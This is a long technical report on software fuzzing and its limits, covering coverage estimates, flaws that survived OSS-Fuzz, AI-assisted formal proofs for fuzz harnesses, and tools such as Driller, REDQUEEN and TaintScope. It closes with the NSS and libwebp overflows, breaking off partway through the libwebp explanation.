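When a fuzzer has found nothing new for a while, its user would like to know whether to stop. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea, gives an estimate. Group the inputs tried so far by the behavior each one caused, such as the path it took through the program. If the fuzzer has tried *n* inputs, and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of behaviors that exactly one input caused, then

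P(the next input shows something new) ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

To see why, we can compare each of the *n* inputs with all the others. An input shows behavior that the others don't exactly when no other input caused the same behavior. This is true of *f*<sub>1</sub> of the *n* inputs, so the next input should show new behavior with a probability of about *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

For example, suppose a fuzzer has made 10 million runs and reached 4,000 different paths, 50 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next input reaches a new path is 50 / 10,000,000, or one in 200,000, regardless of the total number of paths. At 1,000 runs a second, the fuzzer should find a new path about every three minutes.

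The argument assumes that the fuzzer draws every input independently and in the same way. That holds for a generator like Miller's, but AFL changes what it generates in response to what it finds. When AFL discovers a path, it saves the input and makes thousands of variations of it, many of which take the same path. The path soon stops counting as seen only once, so the estimate drops, even though the saved input has brought more unexplored code within reach. Böhme and colleagues later showed that existing methods considerably underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in grey-box fuzzing. Liyanage and colleagues developed a correction for predictions of how fast a fuzzer will find new coverage, which reduced their error by up to a factor of ten.

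A developer would learn little about attackers from even a perfect estimate, because it gives the chance that the *fuzzer's* next input shows something new. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a padding value supplied by the client, so it crashes if the padding is exactly 4,312. The fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without hitting that value. If it picked 32-bit values at random, it would need about 4.3 billion tries on average. An attacker who reads the code can send the right number the first time. The estimate also leaves out any code that the harness never calls, since the fuzzer can't reach it.

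### Flaws that survived years of fuzzing

The same article, by a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, describes serious flaws that remained in three widely used projects after years in OSS-Fuzz. The cases show several ways fuzzing can fail, but they can't show how often it does because the researcher selected projects where it had failed.

GStreamer handles audio and video on the GNOME desktop. On Ubuntu, opening a folder is enough to make GStreamer process a media file inside it, because the desktop makes a thumbnail. In December 2024, after OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GStreamer had two active harnesses, which covered about 19 per cent of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the fuzzing of bzip2, a compression library, covered 93 per cent of its code.

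OSS-Fuzz reports low coverage but can't write the missing harnesses. GitHub suggests that enrolment can also give developers a false sense of security, because they may believe that Google is protecting their project and stop checking, even if the build fails and no fuzzing takes place. One survey found build failures in about 9.4 per cent of OSS-Fuzz projects. Where fuzzing runs but coverage stops growing, harness design is often the cause, accounting for 61.7 per cent of the obstacles that Gao and colleagues studied.

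Poppler, which displays PDF files in Ubuntu's document viewers, has better figures than GStreamer, with 16 harnesses and about 60 per cent coverage. The critical flaw was in DjVuLibre, a separate library that the same viewers use for DjVu, an alternative to PDF popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Ubuntu's viewers included DjVuLibre by default, but the OSS-Fuzz build did not, so OSS-Fuzz wasn't testing it. Kevin Backhouse, a colleague of the researcher, turned the flaw into an attack that takes over a computer when its user opens a malicious file. This gap is harder to spot than GStreamer's because a coverage report lists code that the harnesses don't reach, but omits libraries missing from the build.

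Even libraries included in the build can be poorly fuzzed. Coverage of several of Poppler's dependencies, such as the font library FreeType, was so low that the researcher concluded OSS-Fuzz had compiled them without instrumentation. If so, the fuzzer could run their code but would get no feedback from it, and would search them about as blindly as Miller's original tool did.

Exiv2 reads and writes the metadata in image files, such as the date of a photograph. It joined OSS-Fuzz in 2021, and fuzzing uncovered several vulnerabilities. More than three years later, other researchers were still reporting new ones. GitHub's explanation is that developers commonly test the code that reads files much more thoroughly than the code that writes them. Both can be attacked, although reading seems more exposed because an attacker can supply the file. A website that converts uploaded images or makes thumbnails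 also runs the writing code on the attacker's data.

More harnesses would help in all three projects. Some other bugs survive because they need more data or time than a fuzzer allows. An integer overflow in libxml2, CVE-2022-40303, requires an input larger than two gigabytes, while AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte. Poppler had a flaw in a 32-bit counter that tracks how many parts of the program are using an object. If an attacker raises the counter 2<sup>32</sup> times, it returns to zero, and the program can free memory still in use. Backhouse's demonstration took 12 hours, while fuzzers usually stop a run in well under a second. GitHub knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for such bugs and recommends other methods, including reading the code by hand.

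### Proving that a harness cannot crash

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that no fuzzer has time to try. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) presented joint work with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. Formal verification, or proving that a program meets a precise specification, had usually taken experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

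The 239 entry points in that title are harnesses. They made good starting points because a harness already implies a specification: the library should handle any bytes the fuzzer supplies without failing. Anthropic restated this as a property of the compiled program, which should exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

The cb loop from the start of this report shows how a finite argument can cover so many inputs. If the array `string` has room for 200 characters, the loop is safe as long as `j` is below 200 before every write. `j` starts at zero and grows by one each round, so if the programmer adds a check that ends the loop when `j` reaches 200, no write can happen at 200 or above, however long the input is. Without the check, the argument fails at the step from 199 to 200, where the overflow happens, so a failed attempt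 at a proof can lead directly to a bug.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the real proofs at about 180 million lines in total, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them to trust them, because the core of Rocq, a program for checking proofs, verifies every step and rejects the proof if Claude makes a mistake in its reasoning.

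Along the way Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat (CVE-2026-56132). These bugs differ from the ones in GStreamer, where most of the code had never run. A bug that blocks a no-crash proof must be reachable through the existing harness, so the fuzzer could in principle have found it, but in years of trying it did not. OpenNET does not break the total down by severity, so it is unclear how many of the bugs would have been useful to an attacker.

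EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, as well as proofs for targets that needed no code changes. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version, so users of the old version don't benefit until they update.

The proofs also describe a simplified computer. They treat each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in, running under a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They don't cover bugs that arise from the timing of several threads, from libraries loaded while the program runs, or from faulty hardware. Most servers and phones use x86 or ARM processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so a proof about the RISC-V version of a program does not automatically apply to the x86 or ARM version. A proof that stops at 64 megabytes also doesn't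 rule out an overflow like the one in libxml2, which needs two gigabytes of input.

A verified program can still fail because of software its proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzzed an implementation of the compression format zlib that had been verified in Lean, another proof system. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the verified program needs to run. Anthropic's approach reduces this risk by working on the complete compiled program, but it still depends on accurate models of the processor and Linux.

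A no-crash proof is also limited by its harness. It does not cover functions the harness never calls, so it would not have helped with Exiv2's neglected writing code unless somebody had first written a harness for it. And a library can satisfy the proof but still return wrong results if the harness doesn't check them.

A proof that rules out wrong results needs a fuller specification. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. That proof depends on an accurate description of CPython, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

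## Magic values and checksums: Driller and REDQUEEN

AFL can't work out the password in Zalewski's example step by step. Some tools get past such checks by calculating which input the program requires. Others observe the two values the program compares and copy the required one into the input. Copying gets past many of the exact checks in real software with little overhead, and AFL++ has adopted it.

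### Solving for the input

Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016), in *Driller*, give an example that comes down to four lines of C:

```c
int x;
read(0, &x, sizeof(x));
if (x == 0x0123ABCD)
    vulnerable();
```

The program reads four bytes of input into the number `x` and calls a faulty function if `x` is exactly 0x0123ABCD. AFL would have to guess all four bytes at once.

A symbolic execution tool runs the program with an unknown value, X, in `x` instead of a specific input. The comparison could go either way, so the tool follows both routes and records what each one requires: X = 0x0123ABCD to reach the faulty function, and X ≠ 0x0123ABCD to skip it. The requirements along a route form its path condition. The tool passes the path condition for the faulty function to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. Here the solver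 returns 0x0123ABCD, or 19,114,957 in decimal. An x86 processor stores the lowest byte of a number first, so the tool writes the input as the bytes CD AB 23 01.

The method still works if the program does some arithmetic before the check. In their conference slides, Stephens and colleagues show a program that accepts only a number above 10 whose square is 152,399,025. These two requirements form the path condition, and the solution is 12,345.

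### Path explosion

In larger programs the number of routes quickly becomes unmanageable, a problem called path explosion. Another example in *Driller* reads 100 characters and calls the faulty function if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. Each character may or may not be a B, so checking them one by one doubles the number of routes 100 times, to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Each route is also slow to follow, because the tool interprets the program's instructions instead of running them directly on the processor, and solving the path condition can take a long time.

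AFL does much better on this program. Each B makes the program take the same edge once more, so AFL can save inputs with one B, then two, three, four, eight and sixteen, the counts at which its buckets start. It gets no feedback between 16 and 25, so it has to get from 16 to 25 by luck, for example by copying a block of Bs over other characters.

Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") limits the explosion by following one actual input at a time. Suppose the input is 100 As. The tool runs the program on it and records the condition at each character. It can then reverse any one of those conditions, keep the ones before it, and use the solver to find an input that fits. One run therefore gives at most 100 new inputs. But if the tool did the same with every new input, the number of routes would explode again, so it needs a way to choose which inputs to follow.

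### How Driller combines the two

Driller starts by running AFL alone, and treats it as stuck once AFL has made a number of changes proportional to the input's length without finding a new edge. Driller then passes the inputs that AFL has saved to angr, a symbolic execution engine. Angr retraces each input's path and, at every branch, calls the solver only if the other side is an edge that AFL has never taken. The new inputs go into AFL's queue, and AFL resumes.

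Stephens and colleagues show why the combination helps by adding a magic number to the program that counts Bs. After finding 25 Bs, the program also requires the four-byte value 0x42d614f8. AFL can find the Bs but not the number. Angr follows AFL's input through the first check, so it avoids the other routes. At the second check it finds an edge that AFL has missed, and the solver produces an input with both the 25 Bs and the number.

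Driller treats a program as a set of compartments separated by checks for specific values. Within a compartment, many different values lead to interesting behavior, and a fuzzer explores them quickly. The solver is needed only to find inputs that pass the checks between compartments.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The researchers tested Driller on programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Automatic systems competed to find vulnerabilities, write attacks and patch the software. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) covers the methods of two of the winning systems, Mayhem and Mechanical Phish. According to Aschermann and colleagues, who later built the REDQUEEN fuzzer, every team used fuzzing.

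In the qualifying round, the systems had 24 hours to find inputs that crashed 131 purpose-built programs. Stephens and colleagues left out five that consisted of several communicating parts and ran three methods on the other 126, for up to 24 hours each. AFL alone crashed 68 programs and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Driller crashed 77, including every program that either method had crashed and six that neither had. The top team in the qualifying round also crashed 77, though Stephens and colleagues point out that they had more time to prepare than the contestants.

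Most of this success came from plain fuzzing. AFL got stuck on 41 of the programs it failed to crash, and on the other 17 it kept finding new paths but no crash. Angr found inputs that reached new code in 13 of the 41, which led to nine more crashes. In the remaining 28 it found no such inputs within its limits of one hour and four gigabytes of memory per input. The comparison slightly favors Driller, which had 64 processor cores for symbolic execution in addition to the four cores per program that AFL had in both experiments. More cores might have helped AFL find some of the shorter magic values.

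The benefit was much larger in the 13 programs where the solver helped. In those programs, AFL's first round had found only 28 per cent of the edges that Driller eventually reached. The solver's inputs added 15 per cent, and AFL found the remaining 57 per cent by altering those inputs. The solver therefore helped mainly by getting AFL into areas of code that AFL could then explore.

One of these programs simulates a device for testing electrical circuits. It begins by reading a 32-bit number that selects a mode, and only 13,980 and 809,110 are valid. AFL got stuck there after running 58 blocks of code. Angr supplied both numbers, but AFL soon got stuck again. After a second round of solving, AFL found 271 more blocks, mostly in code that reads a circuit design. The third round produced valid descriptions of circuit components, such as breakers rated at 15 or 20 amps. AFL altered these and,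 after about two and a quarter hours, triggered a crash caused by a missing check on the input.

### Splitting the comparison

A simpler idea is to change the program so that AFL can find the value by itself. In August 2016, a developer nicknamed laf-intel published *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*, which announced an addition to the compiler that splits exact comparisons into a series of smaller ones. The compiler may have done something similar by chance in the CDATA experiment.

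*AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes how the rewriting works for numbers. The compiler first replaces a test such as "greater than or equal to" with separate tests for "greater than" and "equal to". It then separates the sign of a signed number from the rest, and splits values of 16, 32 or 64 bits into single bytes. It also splits calls to functions such as `strcmp` if one of the two strings is fixed at compile time. AFL can then build up the value byte by byte, as it did the start of a JPEG.

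Splitting requires the source code, and it doesn't tell AFL which part of the input to change. In *Steelix*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out that if four bytes out of a thousand have to spell MAZE, AFL still wastes most of its effort on the other 996. Their fuzzer works on compiled programs and measures progress inside each comparison. When a change to one byte turns XXXX into MXXX, it saves the input and tries the neighboring bytes next, since they probably have to match the rest of the word.

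Recording every combination of matching bytes would take too much memory, because even a four-byte comparison has 16. Steelix counts only unbroken runs of correct bytes from the start or end of the value, which is enough to determine which byte to try next. On a test set with artificial bugs, it found about three times as many bugs as laf-intel's version of AFL and another rival in three of four programs. But its measurements slow it down, and Steelix's developers reported that laf-intel executed programs more than seven times as often per second.

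### REDQUEEN copies the value into the input

*REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) avoids the byte-by-byte search. The researchers observed that programs often compare part of the input almost exactly as it arrived. If the input contains "TestSeed" and the program compares that string with "MAGICHDR", replacing "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR" in the input will probably satisfy the check. The researchers call this link between the input and the values in a running program "input-to-state correspondence".

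Their example program has a bug that appears only if the first eight bytes of the input, read as a single number, match the text MAGICHDR. Starting from the input `TestSeedInput`, REDQUEEN takes these steps:

1. It runs the program once and records both sides of each comparison. Here they are `deeStesT` and `RDHCIGAM`, which look reversed because the processor stores the lowest byte first.
2. It makes two more versions of the required value, one larger by one and one smaller by one, because it doesn't know whether the program is testing for equality or for something like "less than".
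3. It converts the values back to the order in which they would appear in a file, which gives MAGICHDR, LAGICHDR and NAGICHDR.
4. It looks for `TestSeed` in the input and replaces it with each of the three.
5. It runs the program on the new inputs, the first of which is `MAGICHDRInput`, and saves any that reach new code.

REDQUEEN can perform these steps without modeling the instructions between reading the input and making the comparison. It may replace the wrong bytes, but each mistake wastes only one run. A symbolic execution tool needs to model every instruction and library function along the way, and a gap in the model can make it fail.

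REDQUEEN also tries a few common conversions, such as writing a number as decimal digits or shortening it to fewer bytes. In the researchers' tests, most of the paths that REDQUEEN found by substitution came from values that the program had lengthened, reversed or left unchanged. Decimal digits accounted for only 1.2 per cent.

Substitution gets harder if the same value occurs in many places. In an input of 32 Zs, the eight Zs that the program compares could start at any of 25 positions. The smallest valid image of an ext4 disk is 64 kilobytes and mostly zeros, so a zero byte could come from more than 60,000 places. REDQUEEN therefore first replaces as much of the input as it can with random bytes, undoing any replacement that changes the program's execution path. This step is called colorization. In the paper's example, the Zs become `QYISLKFYDBYY...` and the program compares `QYISLKFY`,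 which occurs only once in the input.

Recording comparisons can make a run 50 or more times slower, but REDQUEEN records them only once for each saved input and then fuzzes that input at normal speed. On six of eight programs from GNU binutils, a collection of tools for compiled files, substitution found more new paths per minute than any of REDQUEEN's other ways of altering inputs. With `readelf`, for example, substitution found about 77 a minute, while random changes found about 10.

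The researchers also compared REDQUEEN with other tools on these eight programs, in five runs of ten hours each. REDQUEEN reached the most code in every program. Its lead over KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, was statistically significant in all eight, but its leads over two simpler fuzzers, laf-intel on `objdump` and AFLFast on `as-new`, were not.

In `objdump`, REDQUEEN also got past a check it wasn't designed for. The program looks up a section name in a hash table, which turns the name into a number to find the right entry. This removes the direct link between the input and the result. But REDQUEEN records text passed to functions, so it added the name to its list of strings to try, and random changes later put the name in the right place.

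### What 2,600 planted bugs can show

REDQUEEN's most striking result came from LAVA-M, a set of four Unix programs in which other researchers had inserted bugs and listed 2,265 of them. In five-hour runs, REDQUEEN found 2,263 of the listed bugs and missed two in `who`. It also found 337 bugs that LAVA-M's makers had left off the list because they considered them unreachable. One of the makers confirmed these, which brought the total to 2,600.

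In `who` alone, REDQUEEN found 2,134 of 2,136 listed bugs. Angora, which tracks how input bytes move through a program, found 1,443, and Steelix found 194. The other tools' figures come from their own papers and were measured on different machines, but hardware probably doesn't explain such large gaps. In a typical run, REDQUEEN took less than five minutes to find more bugs in `who`, including unlisted ones, than the list contained.

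Planted bugs are useful because researchers know roughly how many there are, so they can calculate what share a tool found, which nobody can do for ordinary software. (The 337 extra bugs show that even this count can be wrong.) But LAVA's bugs typically trigger when certain bytes of the input equal a fixed number, so the test strongly favors a tool built to find such numbers. REDQUEEN's near-perfect score shows that it solves this type of check very well. The score is weak evidence about how many real bugs are behind such checks, or about bugs that need several variables to take unusual values together. Aschermann and colleagues note that the planted bugs are artificial and don't represent real vulnerabilities.

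REDQUEEN found far fewer bugs in ordinary software, but these are better evidence of its practical value. It found 55 new bugs in 16 programs and libraries, and 10 more in two Linux file system drivers. By the time the researchers wrote, 16 of these 65 bugs had received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities.

One was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When mruby enlarged a string, it rounded the new size up to a power of two, and a huge size could overflow and become negative. The developers had written a check for this, but the compiler removed it. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler could assume that a power of two was always positive. The resulting string appeared to cover all of memory. The researchers suspect that REDQUEEN found the necessary 19-digit number by copying it as decimal text. The bug appeared only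 in an optimized build without fuzzing instrumentation, so a fuzzer that had to compile the program specially might have missed it.

### Getting past a checksum

A checksum is harder to satisfy than a magic value because the correct number changes with the rest of the file. Each block of data in a PNG image has a checksum. If a fuzzer changes one pixel, the checksum no longer matches the data, and the program rejects the file before running most of its own code.

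A solver could in theory find a file and a matching checksum together, but it would have to model every step of the calculation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2010) say in *TaintScope* that solvers can't do this for complex checksums such as MD5. Their tool instead makes the program ignore the check, fuzzes the code that runs after it, and then repairs the checksum.

TaintScope first finds the checksum check. It labels every byte of the input and tracks which bytes affect each decision in the program. A checksum depends on many bytes, so TaintScope looks for decisions that depend on more than 16. It then runs the program on valid and deliberately damaged files, and keeps the decisions that always go one way for valid files and the other way for damaged ones. In Adobe Acrobat, this correctly narrowed 5,805 candidates to the one that checks the checksum.

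Next, TaintScope forces the "valid" side of that decision and fuzzes the program, concentrating on bytes that affect sensitive operations such as reserving memory. In images of about 1,000 to 7,000 bytes, fewer than 50 affected how much memory the program reserved. An image's width and height are typical examples, because multiplying two very large values can overflow, and the program then reserves too little memory for the image.

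Finally, TaintScope repairs the files that caused crashes. It keeps all the other data fixed and treats only the checksum field as unknown. The program has already calculated the correct checksum, so the solver only has to work out how to write that known number into the field. This is easy even for MD5, because the solver doesn't have to reverse the hash. Repairs took about five to ten minutes per file in tests, so it made sense to repair only files that had caused a crash or a hang. TaintScope found 27 new vulnerabilities, 12 of them by bypassing a checksum.

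*T-Fuzz* (Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer, 2018) applies the same idea to other kinds of checks. When the fuzzer gets stuck, T-Fuzz finds the checks that its inputs keep failing, removes them, and continues fuzzing the altered program. Peng and colleagues argue in the paper's slides that many checks exist only to reject invalid files, such as one that looks for the letters ELF at the start of a Linux program, and that removing these doesn't create false bugs.

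It can be hard to tell which checks are safe to remove. If T-Fuzz removes one that keeps an array index within bounds, the altered program may crash where the original wouldn't. *Fuzzing Hard-To-Cover Code*, a dissertation that includes T-Fuzz, acknowledges that removing checks produces false positives. T-Fuzz therefore uses symbolic execution to test whether each crash can happen in the original program. Aschermann and colleagues add that T-Fuzz can waste a lot of time before this test, because it starts a new fuzzing process for each altered program and may keep exploring code that no real input can reach.

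REDQUEEN repairs every promising input before saving it, so its queue contains only files that work in the original program. It treats a comparison as a possible checksum when one side comes directly from the input and the other changes as colorization changes the rest of the input. It patches the program so that the comparison always succeeds, and when fuzzing finds an input that reaches new code, it copies the value the program calculated into that input. If the repaired file doesn't reach the new code in the original program, REDQUEEN discards the file and restores the check.

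| Tool | Which checks it disables | When it repairs an input | How it repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintScope | Those that valid files always pass and damaged files always fail | After a crash or hang | Solves for the checksum field |
| T-Fuzz | Those that the fuzzer's inputs keep failing | After a crash | Symbolic execution |
| REDQUEEN | Those that compare a value from the input with one that depends on the rest of it | Before saving it | Copies in the calculated value |

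Repair is harder when one checksum covers another. In REDQUEEN's example, the first eight bytes of the input must equal the sum of all the bytes after them, the next eight must equal the sum of the bytes after those, and the file must then contain the letters RQ. With both sum checks disabled, the fuzzer finds `01234567abcdefghRQ`, for which the program calculates a first sum of 967 and a second of 163. Writing in both numbers at once would fail, because changing the second field changes the first sum. REDQUEEN therefore writes 163 into the second field first. This changes the first sum to 326, which REDQUEEN writes into the first field, and both checks succeed.

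The researchers evaluated checksum repair separately on lodepng, a small library that reads PNG files, comparing REDQUEEN with kAFL, the fuzzer they had built it on, in 15 one-hour runs for each setup. With the checksum tests removed from lodepng, kAFL did well when given a list of PNG's magic values, and REDQUEEN reached the same coverage without the list. With the checksum tests left in, kAFL made almost no progress even with the list. REDQUEEN covered as much code as before, plus the code that calculates the checksums.

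### Where these methods are now

CmpLog is AFL++'s version of REDQUEEN's value copying. It records the values from each comparison's last 256 executions in memory shared with the fuzzer, which avoids REDQUEEN's slow pauses. Fioraldi and colleagues also changed colorization to reject random bytes that make the program more than twice as slow, for example by turning a length field into a huge number. If CmpLog fails to get past a comparison, it tries that comparison less often.

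The benefit of value copying varies widely between programs. Fioraldi and colleagues ran several versions of AFL++ about 20 times each, for roughly 24 hours per run. In libpcap, which reads captured network traffic, only the versions with value copying got far into the code. In libxml2, value copying made almost no difference. That may be because libxml2 makes some comparisons one character at a time, as Zalewski found, so value copying helps less.

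AFL++ also includes laf-intel's method, but it is off by default, according to *README.laf-intel.md*. For checksums, AFL++ lets the tester supply a function that corrects each input before the program runs. This takes some work and knowledge of the format, but it is simple and reliable if the tester can reuse the program's own checksum code.

In *BullsEye*, Ralli and Coppa (2026) adapted CmpLog to MIPS processors, which many routers and other small devices use, because AFL++'s version for compiled programs supported only x86 and ARM. Their fuzzer searches firmware for a known flaw at a chosen location. It also uses the values CmpLog records to estimate how close an input is to passing each check on the way there, and saves inputs that get closer even if they reach no new code. BullsEye reproduced all 40 flaws in the tests, and the best of four other fuzzers reproduced 35. The tests compared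 whole fuzzers, so they don't show how much CmpLog contributed.

### Values that nobody can work backwards to

Value copying fails if the program changes the input too much before comparing it. In the program that squares its input, the recorded values are squares that don't appear in the file, so REDQUEEN has nothing to replace, though a solver can take the square root. REDQUEEN has the same problem with base64, a way of writing binary data as text, but its users could add a conversion for that. Compressed data is harder, and Aschermann and colleagues expect most concolic tools to fail on it too, because changing a decompressed value may require taking a different route through the decompressor. They recommend trying value copying first and using a solver only for the checks that remain.

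Cryptographic hashes set a firmer limit. Suppose a program hashes a password and compares the result with a stored hash. REDQUEEN can read both hashes, but it needs a password that produces the stored one, and designers of cryptographic hashes try to make finding one infeasible. A solver has the same problem. Splitting the comparison doesn't help either. Li and colleagues explain that a hash depends on every byte of the input, so matching one more byte of the hash may mean changing many input bytes at once. Steelix therefore ignores such comparisons.

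A hash stored in a file as a checksum is much easier for a fuzzer to get past, because the program calculates the correct hash for whatever data it receives. The same can be true of a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key. If the program holds the key, a fuzzer could in principle copy the correct value that the program calculates during the check, but an attacker without the key couldn't make the same file.

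A program that checks digital signatures needs only a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The correct signature therefore never appears in the program's memory for a fuzzer to copy, and calculating it would require breaking the signature scheme. TaintScope can force the program past a signature check and find crashes in the code that follows, but it can't turn the crashing file into one that the original program would accept.

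Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to turn off such defenses during testing. Developers who have the source code may need to change only a line or two in the test build. They then have to judge which crashes matter, since an outsider may be unable to get a malicious file signed. They also need to test the signature check separately, because the fuzzer no longer runs it.

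## NSS and libwebp: flaws in code the tests had reached

Magic values and checksums keep a fuzzer out of parts of a program, but a fuzzer can also miss a flaw in code that it runs all the time. This happened for years in two widely used libraries, NSS and libwebp. Both flaws were ordinary buffer overflows, which AddressSanitizer reports as soon as they happen.

### An oversized signature

NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library, copies a digital signature into a 2,048-byte buffer before verifying it. That is enough for an RSA key of 16,384 bits, far longer than anyone normally uses. Ormandy (2021), a researcher at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability-finding team, tried a longer signature. NSS copied all of it, and the extra bytes overwrote the data after the buffer. That data includes a pointer to functions that NSS calls immediately afterwards, so an attacker may be able to choose what the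 program runs next.

Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw, CVE-2021-43527, critical. Firefox was not affected, but Mozilla's advisory warned about email clients and PDF viewers that use NSS to verify signatures. An attacker didn't need a valid signature, because the overflow happens before NSS checks it. A few kilobytes of the letter A could trigger the overflow, as long as the file followed DER, the standard binary format for certificates.

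Reduced to its essentials, the faulty code looks like this:

```c
int load_signature(const char *sig, size_t sig_len, size_t key_len) {
    char buffer[2048];
    if (sig_len != key_len)
        return -1;                  // reject the signature
    memcpy(buffer, sig, sig_len);   // copy it
    return 0;
}
```

The function checks that the signature is as long as the key, but an attacker supplies both. Consider three tests:

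| Test | Signature length | Key length | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 256 | The function rejects the signature |
| 2 | 256 | 256 | The function copies it correctly |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | The copy runs 952 bytes past the buffer |

Tests 1 and 2 together run every line and take the branch both ways, so a coverage tool reports 100 per cent line and branch coverage, but neither test causes the overflow. The two tests also satisfy MC/DC, a stricter measure that safety standards for aircraft software require at the highest level, according to SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026).

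An input reaches the copy if the two lengths are equal, but it triggers the overflow only if they also exceed 2,048 bytes. A 2,000-byte signature covers the same edges as a 256-byte one, so the fuzzer discards it, although it is much closer to the overflow.

A fuzzer may still get above 2,048 by chance. If it set both lengths to the same random number between 0 and 65,535, about 97 per cent of its inputs would overflow the buffer.

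### Why years of fuzzing missed it

The original code dates from October 2003 and became exploitable when developers reorganized it in June 2012. They repeated the mistake in 2017 when they added support for another type of signature, RSA-PSS.

Few projects tested their code as thoroughly as NSS. It was one of the first to join OSS-Fuzz, and Mozilla also fuzzed it with libFuzzer, using its own corpus and ways of altering inputs. Mozilla built a version with AddressSanitizer every night, and the static analyzer Coverity had scanned NSS since at least 2008. Google's Chrome team ran separate tests and fuzzers until Chrome stopped using NSS in 2015. Ormandy found that the tests covered the vulnerable code well, that the corpus contained relevant inputs, and that one of the fuzzers could lengthen the fields of a certificate.

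The main problem was that Mozilla fuzzed each component separately. One harness tested the decoder that turns DER data into objects such as keys, then discarded each object. The fuzzer may well have produced an oversized key, but the harness never used the decoded keys to verify signatures.

Other harnesses ran the verification code, but with hardcoded certificates. The fuzzer could alter the messages of a TLS connection, the kind that secures web traffic, but not the certificate, so none of these harnesses could supply an oversized signature. OSS-Fuzz's report, which combined the coverage of all the harnesses, showed that fuzzers ran the vulnerable code extensively, but it didn't show this limitation. SRLabs recommends using combined reports to find code that no harness reaches. They are useful for that, but they can make code look better tested than it is.

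Ormandy also blamed the fuzzer's 10,000-byte limit on inputs, which NSS itself doesn't have. This was probably a smaller obstacle, because a certificate that triggers the flaw needs a key and a signature of just over 2,048 bytes each, so the smallest such certificates would fit within the limit. He recommended raising the limit to 16,777,215 bytes, the size of the largest certificate a server can present in a TLS connection, passing decoded objects on to the functions that use them, and reporting coverage separately for each fuzzer.

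### The fuzzer that found it

Ormandy found the flaw with an experimental fuzzer whose feedback included the call stack, the chain of function calls leading to the current function. In his example program, one command fills a buffer using a length from the input, which can be too large for the buffer. A second command calls the same function with a safe, fixed length. The second command runs all the code the first does, plus a little more, so a fuzzer that trims its corpus by coverage may keep only the safe command. A fuzzer that also tracks the call stack keeps both, because the function has a different caller in each case.

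His fuzzer also built its inputs differently, by splitting certificates into their component records and recombining the interesting ones. This let it change a field without breaking the format around it.

Ormandy isn't convinced that the discovery shows ordinary coverage was the wrong signal for NSS. He sees no reason why even rudimentary fuzzing couldn't have found the flaw earlier. He had also changed both the feedback and the way the fuzzer made inputs, so one success can't show which change mattered. The discovery does show that random alteration could produce an oversized signature. The older fuzzers missed the flaw mostly because their harnesses kept such signatures away from the vulnerable code, and the combined coverage figure hid this.

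### The libwebp overflow

Fuzzing missed a flaw in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, though the harnesses were not the problem. The flaw came to light in September 2023 after Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an attack exploiting it on the iPhone of a person who worked for a civil society organization in Washington. The attack installed Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group, without the victim tapping anything. Apple reported the flaw to the WebP developers on September 6, and Apple and Google both released fixes within days.

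Apple numbered the flaw CVE-2023-41064, and Google numbered it CVE-2023-4863. Ben Hawkes, a former head of Project Zero, suspected that the two were the same flaw when he published the first detailed analysis, Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, about two weeks after the fix. Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, confirms this from the attackers' files.

The flaw is in the code for Huffman coding, which compresses data by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. In an image that is mostly white, white might have the code 0, grey 10, red 110 and blue 111. No code is the beginning of another, so the decoder can always find where one ends. The file only needs to list the codes' lengths, here 1, 2, 3 and 3, because the decoder can compute the codes from them.

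To decode quickly, libwebp turns the code lengths into a lookup table. The table has 256 entries for the first eight bits of a code, plus extra sections for codes of 9 to 15 bits. The size of those sections depends on the code lengths. The decoder builds five such tables, one after another, in a single buffer.

The developers had calculated the largest table that any valid set of code lengths could produce. In the simplest configuration, the maximum was 654 entries for the first table, 630 for each of the next three and 410 for the last, so the buffer had room for 2,954 entries.

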